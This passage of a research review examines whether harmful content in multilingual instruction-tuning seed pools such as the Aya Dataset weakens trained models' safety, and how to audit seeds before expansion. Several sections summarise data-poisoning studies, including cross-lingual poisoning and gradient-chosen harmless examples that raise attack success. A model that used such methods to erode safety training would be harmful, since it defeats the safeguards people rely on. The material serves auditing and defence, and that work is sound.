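ShareChat covers 95 languages, but Yan and colleagues report its toxicity rates by chatbot rather than by language. About 62% of its conversations are in English and 18% in Japanese, with less than 3% in any other language. For the Detoxify analysis, the team kept only the 72.9% of messages in languages Detoxify supports, which don't include Japanese. English probably makes up around 85% of those messages, so the Detoxify rates mostly measure toxicity in English.

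### Why a low rate may not mean clean data

Even a full set of rates by language would be hard to interpret, because detectors work better in some languages than in others. If p is the prevalence of harmful items, s the detector's sensitivity and c its specificity, the expected flag rate is

s · p + (1 − c) · (1 − p).

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms (c = 1). In one language, 0.5% of the seeds are harmful and the detector finds 80% of them, for a flag rate of 0.4%. In another, 1% are harmful and it finds only 30%, for a flag rate of 0.3%. The second language looks cleaner, but it has twice the share of harmful seeds. Frequent false alarms would distort the comparison in the other direction, by raising a language's flag rate.

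Nikkumbh and colleagues' results for Tiny Aya suggest that something like this can happen in practice. Before they retrained the model, Qwen3Guard classed 71.1% of its answers to harmful requests as refusals in English, but only 50.9% in Swahili. The guard flagged slightly fewer answers as harmful in Swahili (6.2%) than in English (6.9%), although one might expect more harmful answers where the model refuses less often.

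Many of the Swahili answers may have been too muddled to be dangerous, or the guard may have missed some harmful ones. The rise in flags after translation into English suggests that it missed some, but doesn't prove it because the translations weren't checked.

PolygloToxicityPrompts, a test set made from web text in 17 languages, offers only indirect evidence. Models' output tended to be more toxic in languages with fewer resources, but that doesn't show what share of web text is toxic in any language, and it is even weaker evidence of what volunteers wrote for Aya. The test set is more relevant to datasets such as MURI, whose answers come from web documents, because it shows that the web contains toxic text in languages other than English. It also covers too few languages to fill the gap, since at least 48 of the Aya Dataset's 65 are missing from it.

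## Does inherited harmful material make the trained model less safe?

Inherited harmful material may make the trained model less safe, but no published study appears to have shown this for material from an unlabelled multilingual seed pool. Researchers have found that deliberately harmful examples can weaken a model's safety training, but that harmless examples can weaken it too, sometimes in languages that were absent from the training data. A drop in safety after instruction tuning is therefore poor evidence that the seeds were harmful.

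### Deliberately harmful data

Safety training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, but later training can partly undo it. A small number of harmful examples can be enough, according to 2023 work by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues that Nikkumbh and colleagues cite. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study of deliberate poisoning by Dillon Bowen and colleagues, in which a small percentage of harmful examples reduced safety even though the rest of the data was harmless. In 2025, Samuele Poppi and colleagues found that an attack through training data in one language can also make the model less safe in others.

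These results make it reasonable to worry about inherited harmful content, including the malicious submissions that Singh and colleagues considered possible in Aya. But the attack studies used examples chosen for their effect, so they don't show how much damage a few scattered accidental ones do, such as a volunteer's family remedy that happens to be poisonous.

### Why a drop in safety proves little about the seeds

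Let h be the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Call it h_base before tuning, h_all after tuning on a whole seed pool, and h_clean after tuning on the same pool with its harmful items replaced by harmless ones. Then

h_all − h_base = (h_clean − h_base) + (h_all − h_clean).

Testing a model only before and after tuning measures the combined effect of tuning on harmless data and of the harmful items. If the model's rate of harmful responses rises from 5% to 18%, the harmful items could account for all 13 percentage points or for none of them.

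Fraser and colleagues found that models can become much less safe after training on ordinary instruction data. They trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 English pairs from versions of either Dolly or Alpaca without safety-related questions. They then tested each model with 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public safety test. Both models complied substantially more often after training on either dataset. A few bad answers may have remained in the data, but harmful rows are an unlikely explanation because OpenAI's service had flagged almost nothing in either dataset.

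In another test, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, which damaged its safety far less. Because the training procedure was the same, they conclude that unfamiliar content or formatting was the main cause of the damage. When expansion replaces seed answers with answers from a stronger model, those are also unfamiliar to the model being trained. Replacing a harmful answer could therefore remove the inherited harm but still make the model less safe.

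### The same harmless pairs in nine languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied how fine-tuning on harmless data in different languages affects safety. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,000 English pairs from Dolly seeds, and checked by hand that none contained toxic language or discussed a potentially harmful subject. Gemini then translated the pairs into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

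The team trained six small models on one language at a time, with three runs for each combination. They evaluated 357 models, including the originals and some variations in settings. They tested each one on SORRY-Bench in English and in the language of its training data. Native speakers corrected the translated requests, and an automatic judge assessed English translations of the answers.

The largest rise they highlight was in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a Google model, which complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests after training in Portuguese. Models usually started with lower compliance in other languages than in English, which makes a large multiple easier to reach. The smallest models from each family had these compliance rates on the English test:

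| Model | Before training | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The Hindi pairs were translations of the same checked English pairs, but a developer who had trained only the Hindi version of Gemma might have seen the rise from 30% to 77% and looked for harmful Hindi rows.

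Translation could have introduced some harm. Native speakers reviewed a tenth of each translated set and rated 17% of the Irish sample inaccurate, compared with no more than 2% in any other language. The reviewers were checking meaning, so they might not have reported every harmful sentence. But the English pairs needed no translation, and training on them alone more than doubled Gemma's compliance.

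The falls in the Qwen row may mean that Qwen3-0.6B became worse at answering any request rather than safer, since it also complied less with ordinary requests after training. When Hawkins and colleagues trained models for five passes through the data instead of one, compliance with harmful requests often fell to zero, apparently because the models were breaking down. Safety tests therefore need to include harmless requests too, so that a broken model isn't mistaken for a safe one.

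The training settings also made rapid change more likely. Under a milder setting, Gemma-3-1B-IT's compliance in English rose to between 37% and 45%, depending on the training language, still above 30%. In tests on a few models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, compliance in English rose for Llama and fell for Qwen. Current flagship models could behave differently.

### Korean answers without Korean training data

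Nikkumbh and colleagues trained Tiny Aya on 1,800 screened Bactrian-X rows in English, Korean and Chinese. They then gave it 291 harmful requests in each language. Averaged over three runs, the share of Korean answers that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. The share in Chinese rose by 4.4 points, and the team detected no change in English.

They repeated the training with different data and measured the Korean rise each time:

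| Training data | Rows | Rise in flagged Korean answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bactrian-X in English, Korean and Chinese | 1,800 | 12.7 points |
| Bactrian-X in English and Chinese only | 1,747 | 13.2 points |
| Bactrian-X in English only | 600 | 8.0 points |
| A smaller Bactrian-X set | 519 | 12.6 points |
| Aya Dataset in English, Korean and Chinese | 519 | 9.4 points |

Harmful Korean rows can't explain the rise in the runs that had no Korean rows. Harmful English or Chinese rows could in principle, because the guard model that screened the data may have missed some. Hawkins and colleagues' hand-checked data is better evidence that training can reduce safety without any harmful rows.

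The last two rows of the table are the closest this study comes to testing unlabelled seeds. The Aya pairs did no more measured damage than the same number of screened Bactrian-X rows, but that is weak evidence that the Aya pairs were clean. If the published flag rates for Aya apply, the 519 pairs would contain about one flagged answer and perhaps one flagged request. Any damage from so few would probably be too small to detect.

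Human readers also judged the Korean answers less safe after training, but by a smaller margin than the guard did. Three native Korean readers from outside the team, who did not know which model had written each answer, found that unsafe answers rose by 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points in a run where the guard measured a rise of 14.1. One of the paper's authors, also reading blind, marked more answers unsafe after training in two separate samples, but neither difference was statistically significant.

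After training, the guard also flagged more of the model's Korean answers to harmless requests, an increase of 5.5 percentage points. A change in style may explain part of the increase, but nobody read those answers to check.

Nikkumbh and colleagues also considered whether general damage to the model explained the rise in flagged Korean answers, since its score for ordinary tasks fell from 6.32 to 5.89 out of 7. Random weight changes as large as those from training produced no detectable rise. Training the model to summarise news improved its summaries, but flagged Korean answers still rose by 4.5 points. General damage therefore seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, though training on news summaries also lowered the score for ordinary tasks.

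The evidence from a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, is less clear. The guard flagged 19.2% of the model's Korean answers before training and 40.3% after, but only two of four human readers detected a rise.

### Did training on Aya data make a model more toxic?

Üstün and colleagues measured toxicity in the Aya model, which they trained on a mixture of xP3x, the Aya Dataset, translated data and other sources. They compared it with mT0x, a model trained on xP3x alone. They gave both models non-toxic sentence openings in 14 languages, generated 25 continuations per opening from each model, and scored them with Perspective.

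The Aya model was less toxic than mT0x in all 14 languages. On average, an opening had an 8% chance of producing at least one continuation with a toxicity score above 0.5. If the risk were the same for every opening, about one continuation in 300 would score that high. Both models had much higher rates in German and Portuguese, but Perspective tends to give German text high scores, which may explain some of the difference.

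A second test had the models continue sentences about groups of people, such as "All Black women are", in seven languages. The Aya model was less toxic than mT0x on average in six of them but more toxic in English, where it wrote more toxic continuations about Asian people, white men and Indian men.

These comparisons can't show what the Aya Dataset's own harmful pairs did, because none of them removed the flagged pairs while leaving everything else the same. The dataset made up only about 0.1% of the 203 million examples in the mixture, although the developers gave some sources extra weight. The mixture also included 6.8 million examples with answers from Cohere's Command model. Üstün and colleagues think the Aya model learned from these examples to refuse some harmful requests, so the examples could have hidden any damage from a few harmful pairs.

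The team also gave the Aya model openly harmful requests before any safety training. Human annotators judged 89% to 90% of its answers harmful in English, Arabic and Hindi. GPT-4, which judged answers in more languages, rated 65% harmful in Zulu. The researchers attribute this lower figure to the model's weaker ability to write usable answers in Zulu. A model that already complies with about nine in ten harmful requests can't become much less safe, so it would be a poor choice for testing the effect of harmful seeds.

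### The closest experiment so far

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, compared models trained on different parts of the Aya Dataset. They wanted to find training pairs that weaken safety, including ones that look harmless. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and its internal activity can be recorded at each one. For every Aya pair, they compared this activity with the model's average activity on known safe and unsafe pairs. A pair scored higher the closer it was to the unsafe average relative to the safe one.

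They then trained four models on the lowest-scoring 20% of the pairs or on a random 20%. They did the same with a second dataset, Nemotron-Safety-Guard, using only examples that already had a "safe" label. The table gives the number of harmful answers on LinguaSafe, a safety test in 12 languages, as judged by Llama Guard 3:

| Model | Aya, random | Aya, lowest-scoring | Nemotron, random | Nemotron, lowest-scoring |
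|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4,901 | 3,348 | 2,148 | 431 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,484 | 1,824 | 2,192 | 155 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3,874 | 3,250 | 3,273 | 742 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3,930 | 1,922 | 2,472 | 636 |

Li and colleagues found that all four models gave many more harmful answers after training on the highest-scoring 20% of Aya than after training on the lowest-scoring 20%. So the choice of Aya pairs affects safety even when the amount of data stays the same.

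The high-scoring pairs were not all harmful. Li and colleagues inspected some and found many invented stories about disasters, crime or violence, along with harmless text that contained alarming words. They describe such pairs as "not necessarily explicitly unsafe".

The published flag rates for Aya also suggest that most of the high-scoring pairs were not harmful by OpenAI's standard. The high-scoring fifth of the dataset contains about 41,000 pairs. Even if it included all of the roughly 200 flagged requests and 490 flagged answers, each in a separate pair, less than 2% of its pairs would be flagged. The unflagged pairs could therefore have caused most of the difference.

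The Nemotron results support this reading, since selection made an even bigger difference among examples labelled "safe". Some of those labels may be wrong. A safety dataset may also contain many refusals, and selecting many of them would teach a model to refuse more often.

The Aya selections may also differ in their mix of languages. Li and colleagues used extra layers to score pairs in 18 languages but only one shared layer for the rest. Adding the extra scores probably widens the range of scores in those 18 languages, which would put more of their pairs at both ends of the ranking.

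### An experiment that would isolate inheritance

To measure h_all − h_clean, researchers need two training sets that differ only in their harmful items. Native speakers should first read the seeds and mark the harmful ones, because detectors miss too much harmful content that is politely worded. The researchers would then expand the pool once, recording which seeds each new example came from. One training set would contain the whole expanded pool, and in the other they would replace each harmful seed and its descendants with harmless examples of the same language, task and length.

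Deleting the harmful examples would make the second set smaller, and any difference in safety might come from its size. A third set that keeps the harmful seeds and replaces the same number of harmless ones would help to rule out an effect of the replacement itself. If the third model behaved like the first and the second was safer than both, the harmful seeds would be the likely cause of the difference.

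The starting model should already refuse most harmful requests, and the tests should cover several languages, including some that are absent from the training data. The tests should also include ordinary questions, because SORRY-Bench measures whether a model complies with harmful requests. A model that had learned to recommend burning charcoal to heat a cold bedroom could still get a perfect score. Native speakers would need to judge a sample of answers to both harmful requests and ordinary questions, without knowing which model wrote them.

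Repeated runs are essential because chance details, such as the order of the examples, affect the result. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues report, compliance ranged from 73% to 82% across five runs with the same data and settings. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to be detected, each training set needs roughly

15.7 · (σ / d)²

runs for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

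The three Korean results from Nikkumbh and colleagues' main experiment have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so detecting a 2-point difference would take around 17 runs per training set. With the spread in Fraser and colleagues' extreme case, it would take about 60 runs per set. These estimates are rough because they rest on three and five runs respectively, and using the same example order for each pair of models might reduce the number needed.

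A pool with very few harmful seeds might produce a difference much smaller than 2 points. The experiment could then put an upper limit on the damage from that pool, but the limit wouldn't apply to a pool with ten times as many harmful seeds.

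## How can a seed pool be audited before it is expanded?

A builder can audit a seed pool by running two different detectors on it and having native speakers read every seed that either one flags, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is the best evidence about harm that the detectors miss, but it has to be large. If someone reads 100 random seeds in a language and finds nothing harmful, up to about 3% of that language's seeds could still be harmful.

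A full audit has eight steps:

1. Write down what counts as harmful.
2. Trace where each seed came from, and recover any harm labels it once had.
3. Group the duplicates.
4. Run two unlike detectors on the requests and answers separately.
5. Have native speakers read all the flagged seeds and a random sample of the unflagged ones in each language.
6. Estimate the prevalence of harm in each language.
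7. Compare the estimate with a limit chosen in advance, and decide whether to expand.
8. Check a sample of the expanded data in the same way.

None of the projects described so far reports doing all of this.

### Why start with the seeds?

Reading the seeds takes far less time than reading everything made from them. M2Lingual has 14,140 seeds but about 182,000 rows. At one item a minute, a team would need about 240 hours to read the seeds and more than 3,000 to read the whole dataset, even if a six-turn conversation took no longer to read than a single pair. Auditing the seeds saves even more time for a translated dataset such as Bactrian-X, because readers of one language can check them all.

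But a seed audit can't find introduced harm, which is why the last step is necessary.

### Definitions, origins and duplicates

The written definition of harmful content should cover polite but dangerous advice as well as toxicity, with separate rules for requests and answers. It should also include examples of what is not harmful, such as a question about the signs of breast cancer. Since offensiveness varies between communities, speakers of each language should add local examples before reviewers start reading. If the builder changes the definition partway through, someone has to reread the earlier items.

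Seeds are easiest to trace when the data includes their source. Aya Collection rows include the source dataset and the template number, so a builder can look up the original corpus and copy over any harm labels. For pairs from OpenAssistant, the builder could recover the volunteers' tags by matching the text against the original release. Edited pairs in the Aya Dataset have no source field, and an edit may have changed the text too much to match, so these seeds should keep the status "never judged".

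Reviewers need to read only one copy of an exact duplicate, provided the builder records where all the copies are. Near-duplicates need more care because a pool can contain both a dangerous answer and its corrected version, as the Aya Dataset may. Reviewers should see both, since a script that keeps only one might keep the dangerous one.

Duplicates can also make a sample look larger than it is. If a builder reads about 3,000 Bactrian-X rows that consist of 58 seeds in 52 languages each, the builder has checked only 58 seeds for inherited harm.

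### Choosing detectors and organising the reading

Two classifiers trained on the same comments tend to miss the same harmful content. A guard model and a toxicity classifier make a better pair, or one detector could be run on the original text and another on an English translation. If no detector covers a language, human readers have to find the harmful content in that language themselves.

Readers should see flagged and unflagged seeds mixed together in random order, without the detectors' results, because seeing a flag could influence their judgement. They should judge the request and the answer separately, and at least two people should read each seed without seeing each other's marks.

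A second reader can greatly change the result. In one test by Nikkumbh and colleagues, one of the authors marked 83 of 150 Korean answers from the original Granite model as unsafe (55%). A native speaker from outside the team read answers to 75 of the same requests and marked nine as unsafe (12%). Two more outside readers largely agreed with the native speaker (Cohen's kappa of 0.65 and 0.79) but not with the author (0.28 and 0.15). All the requests were deliberately harmful, so borderline answers were probably common. Readers of ordinary seeds would agree more often, but if only a few seeds are harmful, a handful of borderline ones could still double the count.

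A third reader can settle disagreements, but the builder should keep all the judgements and report two figures, one for seeds that every reader marked harmful and one for seeds that at least one reader did. The majority isn't always right, since the outvoted reader may be the only one who recognised a regional slur.

The builder should also protect the readers, starting by telling them what kinds of material to expect before they agree to the work. They should be able to skip an item or stop without giving a reason, work in short sessions, and talk to someone afterwards. The random order helps a little, because most of what they read will be harmless. Protecting readers is hardest in languages where few are available, because the same one or two people would have to read everything. Members of a group that a slur targets are often the best judges of it, but they shouldn't have to read all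 the abuse aimed at them.

### What does a clean sample prove?

If a share p of the seeds is harmful, the chance that n random seeds are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

| Random seeds read, none harmful | 95% upper bound on prevalence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

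Reading 3,000 seeds in each of the Aya Dataset's 65 languages would mean 195,000 readings, almost as many as there are pairs in the dataset. Some languages have fewer than 3,000 pairs. Kurdish has 79, so the builder should have someone read them all, which removes the sampling uncertainty and leaves only the reader's mistakes. The same applies to the 100 seeds per language that Maheshwary and colleagues drew from Aya for M2Lingual.

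An audit that combines languages can miss a high rate of harmful content in one of them. If an audit of 3,000 seeds spread evenly over 65 languages finds no harmful content, the upper bound on the average rate across those languages is about 0.1%. But each language contributes only about 46 seeds, so the upper bound for any one language is about 6.5%.

The bound also assumes that readers notice every harmful seed. If they notice only 60%, it rises to 3 / (0.6n), so when they flag none of 100 seeds, the bound is 5% rather than 3%. Auditors can estimate the share that readers notice by planting some known harmful seeds and counting how many are found. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on links between computer-checked proofs, describes similar experiments in software research, in which Briand and colleagues put 15 to 29 known defects into each of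 four documents before professionals inspected them. Planted seeds should be as subtle as the real ones, or the test will overestimate how many harmful seeds readers notice.

A pool is likely to meet the bound only if its true rate of harmful seeds is well below it. A sample of 3,000 has only a 5% chance of containing no harmful seeds if the true rate is 0.1%, and a 74% chance if the rate is 0.01%. If the readers find one harmful seed, the bound rises to about 4.7 / n, where n is the sample size. If they find two, it rises to about 6.3 / n.

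Estimating a low rate takes even more reading than putting an upper bound on it. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) discusses the same problem for social media, where violations that moderators missed may be as rare as one post in 1,000. It targets a standard error of at most 20% of the estimate, which at that rate would require reading about 25,000 random posts.

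### Correcting the flag rate

Since so much reading is expensive, a builder may want to estimate prevalence from the detector's flag rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for the expected flag rate gives

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper and derives for language models that judge text.

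Suppose a detector flags 0.8% of 7,000 seeds, or 56. If its sensitivity is 0.6 and its specificity 0.995, the estimate is

(0.008 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.003 / 0.595 ≈ 0.5%.

That is about 35 harmful seeds. The detector would have caught 21 of them and missed 14, and its other 35 flags would be false alarms.

The estimate depends heavily on the detector's specificity. With a specificity of 0.993 instead of 0.995, it falls to 12 harmful seeds, and with 0.997 it rises to 59. To measure the specificity to within 0.2 percentage points, the builder would have to test the detector on about 5,000 harmless items.

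Published tests are often much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, uses the same correction with a specificity of 91 out of 94. It repeatedly resamples both its data and these test results to show how uncertain the corrected figures are, and a seed audit should do the same.

A very low flag rate can make the formula useless. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 0.2% of the 7,000 seeds, a rate close to the published ones for Aya and M2Lingual. The formula then estimates that −1.4% of the seeds are harmful, which is impossible. A specificity of 0.99 should produce about 70 false alarms, but the detector flagged only 14 seeds, so its specificity on this pool must be higher. If it is 0.998, all 14 flags could be false alarms and the pool might contain no harmful seeds.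 If it is 1, all 14 flags are correct, and the pool would contain about 23 harmful seeds at a sensitivity of 0.6, or 70 at a sensitivity of 0.2.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* replaces negative estimates with zero. In a safety audit, readers could easily mistake that zero for proof that the pool is clean. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on language models that check the work of automated sales agents, describes a case in which the checker flagged nothing, so there was no signal to correct. The paper concludes that a rate near zero from an insensitive checker is almost no evidence of the true rate.

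The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. That paper also describes prediction-powered inference, which needs no error rates from another dataset. People read a random sample of the pool, and the builder adjusts their result if the detector flagged more or less of the sample than of the whole pool:

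prevalence = share harmful in sample + λ · (flag rate in pool − flag rate in sample).

The weight λ depends on how closely the detector agrees with the readers. If readers find 0.6% of the sample harmful, the detector flags 1.1% of the sample and 0.8% of the pool, and λ is 0.5, then the estimated harmful share of the pool is 0.45%.

A builder who has followed the fifth step can also estimate the number of harmful seeds from the readers' counts. Suppose readers confirm 21 of the 56 flagged seeds, then read 1,000 of the 6,944 unflagged ones and find two harmful. At that rate, about 14 of all the unflagged seeds are harmful, which brings the total to 35, the same as before. Because the estimate for the unflagged seeds is based on only two harmful ones, its 95% interval runs from 2 to 50, and the total could be anywhere from 23 to 71. This range is wide, but it is more reliable than a precise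 figure based on a guess about specificity.

### Estimating what both detectors missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and letting them go, then seeing how many of a second catch have marks. The same method, capture and recapture, works with two detectors. If they flag n₁ and n₂ items, and m items are on both lists, the estimated total is

n₁ · n₂ / m.

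Zhao and colleagues reported that one detector flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user turns, another flagged 6.05%, and both flagged 3.73%. The estimated share of harmful user turns is therefore 8.12 × 6.05 / 3.73, or about 13.2%. At least one detector flagged 10.46%, so both would have missed about 2.7%, or around 70,000 turns. For the chatbot's turns, the same calculation gives an estimate of 8.1%, and both detectors would have missed about 1.5% of all chatbot turns.

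The method assumes that the detectors work independently, which is doubtful. Both detect crude insults more easily than hints, so their lists probably overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) reports the same problem. The study used a keyword search and a language-based classifier to find questions about Africa and Latin America among 2,000 questions on a betting site. The two methods found 75 between them, and the estimated total was 91, but the methods were positively correlated.

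Both detectors may miss the same harm. If neither can detect polite advice to burn charcoal indoors, the overlap between their lists can't be used to estimate how much of it the pool contains.

False alarms push the estimate up instead. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* gives a simple case in which one list is complete and correct, a quarter of the items on the other are wrong, and the estimate is a third too high. If a fifth of the WildChat flags raised by only one detector were wrong and all those raised by both were right, the estimate would fall from 13.2% to 10.8%.

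Removing the false alarms first, by having people read the flags, makes the method more useful for a seed pool. When the counts are small, the Chapman version is safer, because it still gives an answer when the lists share nothing:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

Two human readers can replace the detectors. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) considers two people who search separately for papers to include in a literature review, and gives a formula for the average number of papers that both miss. Human readers' lists have the same weakness, since two readers may both overlook the same subtle harm, so capture and recapture is best used as a rough check on the random sample, not a replacement for it.

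### Finding seeds by their effect on a model

Data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to something a model does. The direct way is to remove one example, train the model again and see what changes, but that takes a separate training run for every example. Influence functions approximate the result using gradients. An example's gradient shows how training on it would change the model's weights. If a seed's gradient points the same way as that of a known harmful answer, training on the seed should make such answers more likely. The simplest score is

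cos(g_seed, g_harmful),

which is 1 when the two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. A cheaper method compares the model's internal activity on the two texts, as Li, Song and colleagues did for the Aya Dataset.

These scores can find examples that weaken safety without being harmful themselves. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Luxi He and colleagues used gradients to pick 100 harmless examples. After a model was trained on them, more than 70% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists or maths questions.

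Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, used a model's internal activity to find harmless-looking training examples that weaken safety. They scored the Alpaca dataset in about half an hour with 18.4 GB of graphics memory. Training Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples raised its rate of harmful answers on one safety test from 3.5% to 39%, compared with 18.5% for random examples. To find the same kind of data, *DataShield* (2026) ranks examples by how far they shift a model towards complying with requests.

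Researchers usually test whether attribution can find harmful examples by hiding some in harmless data. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), a method based on a model's internal activity identified 250 harmful examples among 5,000 almost perfectly. But those examples made up 5% of the data and all came from the same source, which made them much easier to find than a few harmful examples of different kinds would be in a seed pool.

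Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, used a more realistic mixture. They ran Llama Guard on more than 40,000 examples, had people check the fewer than 200 it flagged, and used the confirmed ones to search for others with gradient-based attribution. When they mixed in 97 harmful examples from ToxicChat, a set of real chats, attribution's top 100 results contained 51 of them and WildGuard's contained 46. On a second set, WildGuard did slightly better.

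Refusals cause particular trouble. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, hid fewer than 100 harmful examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, then repeated the test with safe refusals in the mix. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every harmful example comes first:

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
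| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Internal activity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Gradients (LESS), Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |

A refusal and a harmful answer to the same request share a subject and many words, and the attribution methods often confused them. The test otherwise favoured these methods, because the known harmful examples came from the same datasets as the hidden ones. A dataset builder who deleted every high-scoring seed could easily remove the refusals that teach a model to be safe.

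### Attribution in more than one language

Reddy and colleagues screened Tulu 3, an open instruction dataset with 939,343 examples, including about 100,000 from Aya. They scored each example by comparing its gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, an English safety dataset. This took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. Removing the top-scoring 20% made three small models harder to attack. For the Qwen model, the success rate of one attack fell from 47.7% to 37%, while removing a random 20% didn't help.

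The screening removed 11.7% of the Aya examples in Tulu 3, and a language model that judged the same data by its content removed 19.2%. Both methods had to remove 20% of Tulu 3 whatever it contained, so neither figure measures how much of Aya is harmful. Reddy and colleagues' examples of removed data include a chatbot's reply to "hi" and a refusal to help someone share illegal pornography.

The screening removed roughly a fifth of the English examples in the Aya subset, a larger share than for any other language, compared with about 11% of the rest. Reddy and colleagues suggest that Tulu 3's data may be unusually clean, but the method could also be less sensitive in other languages, since the unsafe answers it used for comparison were in English.

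A test by Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, makes that second explanation plausible. They tested whether several attribution methods could match English questions to the same questions in Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish. On a set of maths problems, LESS was right 14% of the time and another gradient method, DataInf, 7%, though DataInf was almost perfect when the related examples were in the same language. Their own method reached 60%. None of this data was harmful, but a method that can't match a maths problem to its Korean translation may also fail to match a harmful English answer to a Korean one. Builders should therefore include confirmed harmful seeds in each language among the comparison examples.

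Even in one language, a high influence score doesn't prove much about a single example. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without text containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions gave high scores to the text the models had learned it from. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 attribution methods and finds that different families of methods agree only partly about which examples matter.

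Attribution is most useful after readers have confirmed some harmful seeds, when it can help find more candidates for them to read, including some that text search misses. In *LoRIF* (2026), gradient methods gave high scores to a training example that a similarity search hadn't found. The request framed an attack on a minority as a story about an alternate future, and the answer added a disclaimer and then complied.

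### Searching the whole pool

With an index, a builder can search every seed at once for a word or phrase. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes indexing 1.5 terabytes of web text in French, German, Italian and Swiss German. Indexing the 634 GB of German took nearly eight hours, but each search then took under two seconds. Seed pools are thousands of times smaller, so an ordinary laptop could index one.

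Altemir Marinas and colleagues argue that samples can miss small clusters of toxic text that a full search would find. In a seed pool, once a reader finds one answer that recommends burning charcoal indoors, a search for "charcoal" and its translations could find similar answers in minutes, including any the random sample missed. Searching for the contributor's user_id may find more harmful answers.

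A search index's settings need checking for each language. Altemir Marinas and colleagues' main search field drops common English words and turns accented letters into plain ones. The usual list of such words includes "not", so a search of that field would not distinguish "burn charcoal indoors" from "do not burn charcoal indoors". Their index also keeps an exact copy of the text, which avoids the problem. A search can only find what someone thinks to look for, so it can't show that a pool is free of harmful content.

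### Deciding whether to expand

The builder should choose the limit before seeing any results and compare it with the upper end of the estimate, not the middle. In the example with 7,000 seeds, readers found 21 harmful seeds among the flagged ones and two in the sample of 1,000. About 12 more would remain among the seeds nobody had read, and possibly as many as 43. M2Lingual made roughly 12 rows from each Aya Dataset seed, including a copy of the seed. At that rate, the remaining harmful seeds could turn into about 140 harmful rows, or as many as 500.

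If the builder's limit is 200 rows, the middle estimate is within it but the upper estimate is above it. If the builder read 3,000 unflagged seeds instead of 1,000 and found six harmful ones, the upper estimate would fall to about 17 seeds, or 200 rows. The extra reading helps by narrowing the estimate and by finding some of the harmful seeds. A builder might reasonably set a much lower limit for advice that could kill someone than for mild rudeness.

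Each language needs its own decision about whether to expand its seeds. If a language fails the audit, the builder can have people read the rest of its seeds, or leave that language out and expand the others.

After expansion, readers should check a random sample from each step and language, with no more than one row from any seed. If a translation step adds harm to 1% of rows, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Readers should judge each row before using the lineage record to look up its seed. If the step introduced the harm, the builder should check other rows from that step. If the harm was already in the seed, the first audit missed it, and the builder should check the other rows made from that seed.

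## What should be done with flagged seeds?

Someone should read each flagged seed before the builder decides its fate, because many flags are wrong. If only the answer is harmful, the builder can usually keep the seed and replace the answer. Deleting the seed protects best against later mistakes, but false flags affect some groups more than others, and small languages have few seeds to spare. Whatever the builder chooses, a lineage record lets them find everything that came from the seed.

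### Four choices for one seed

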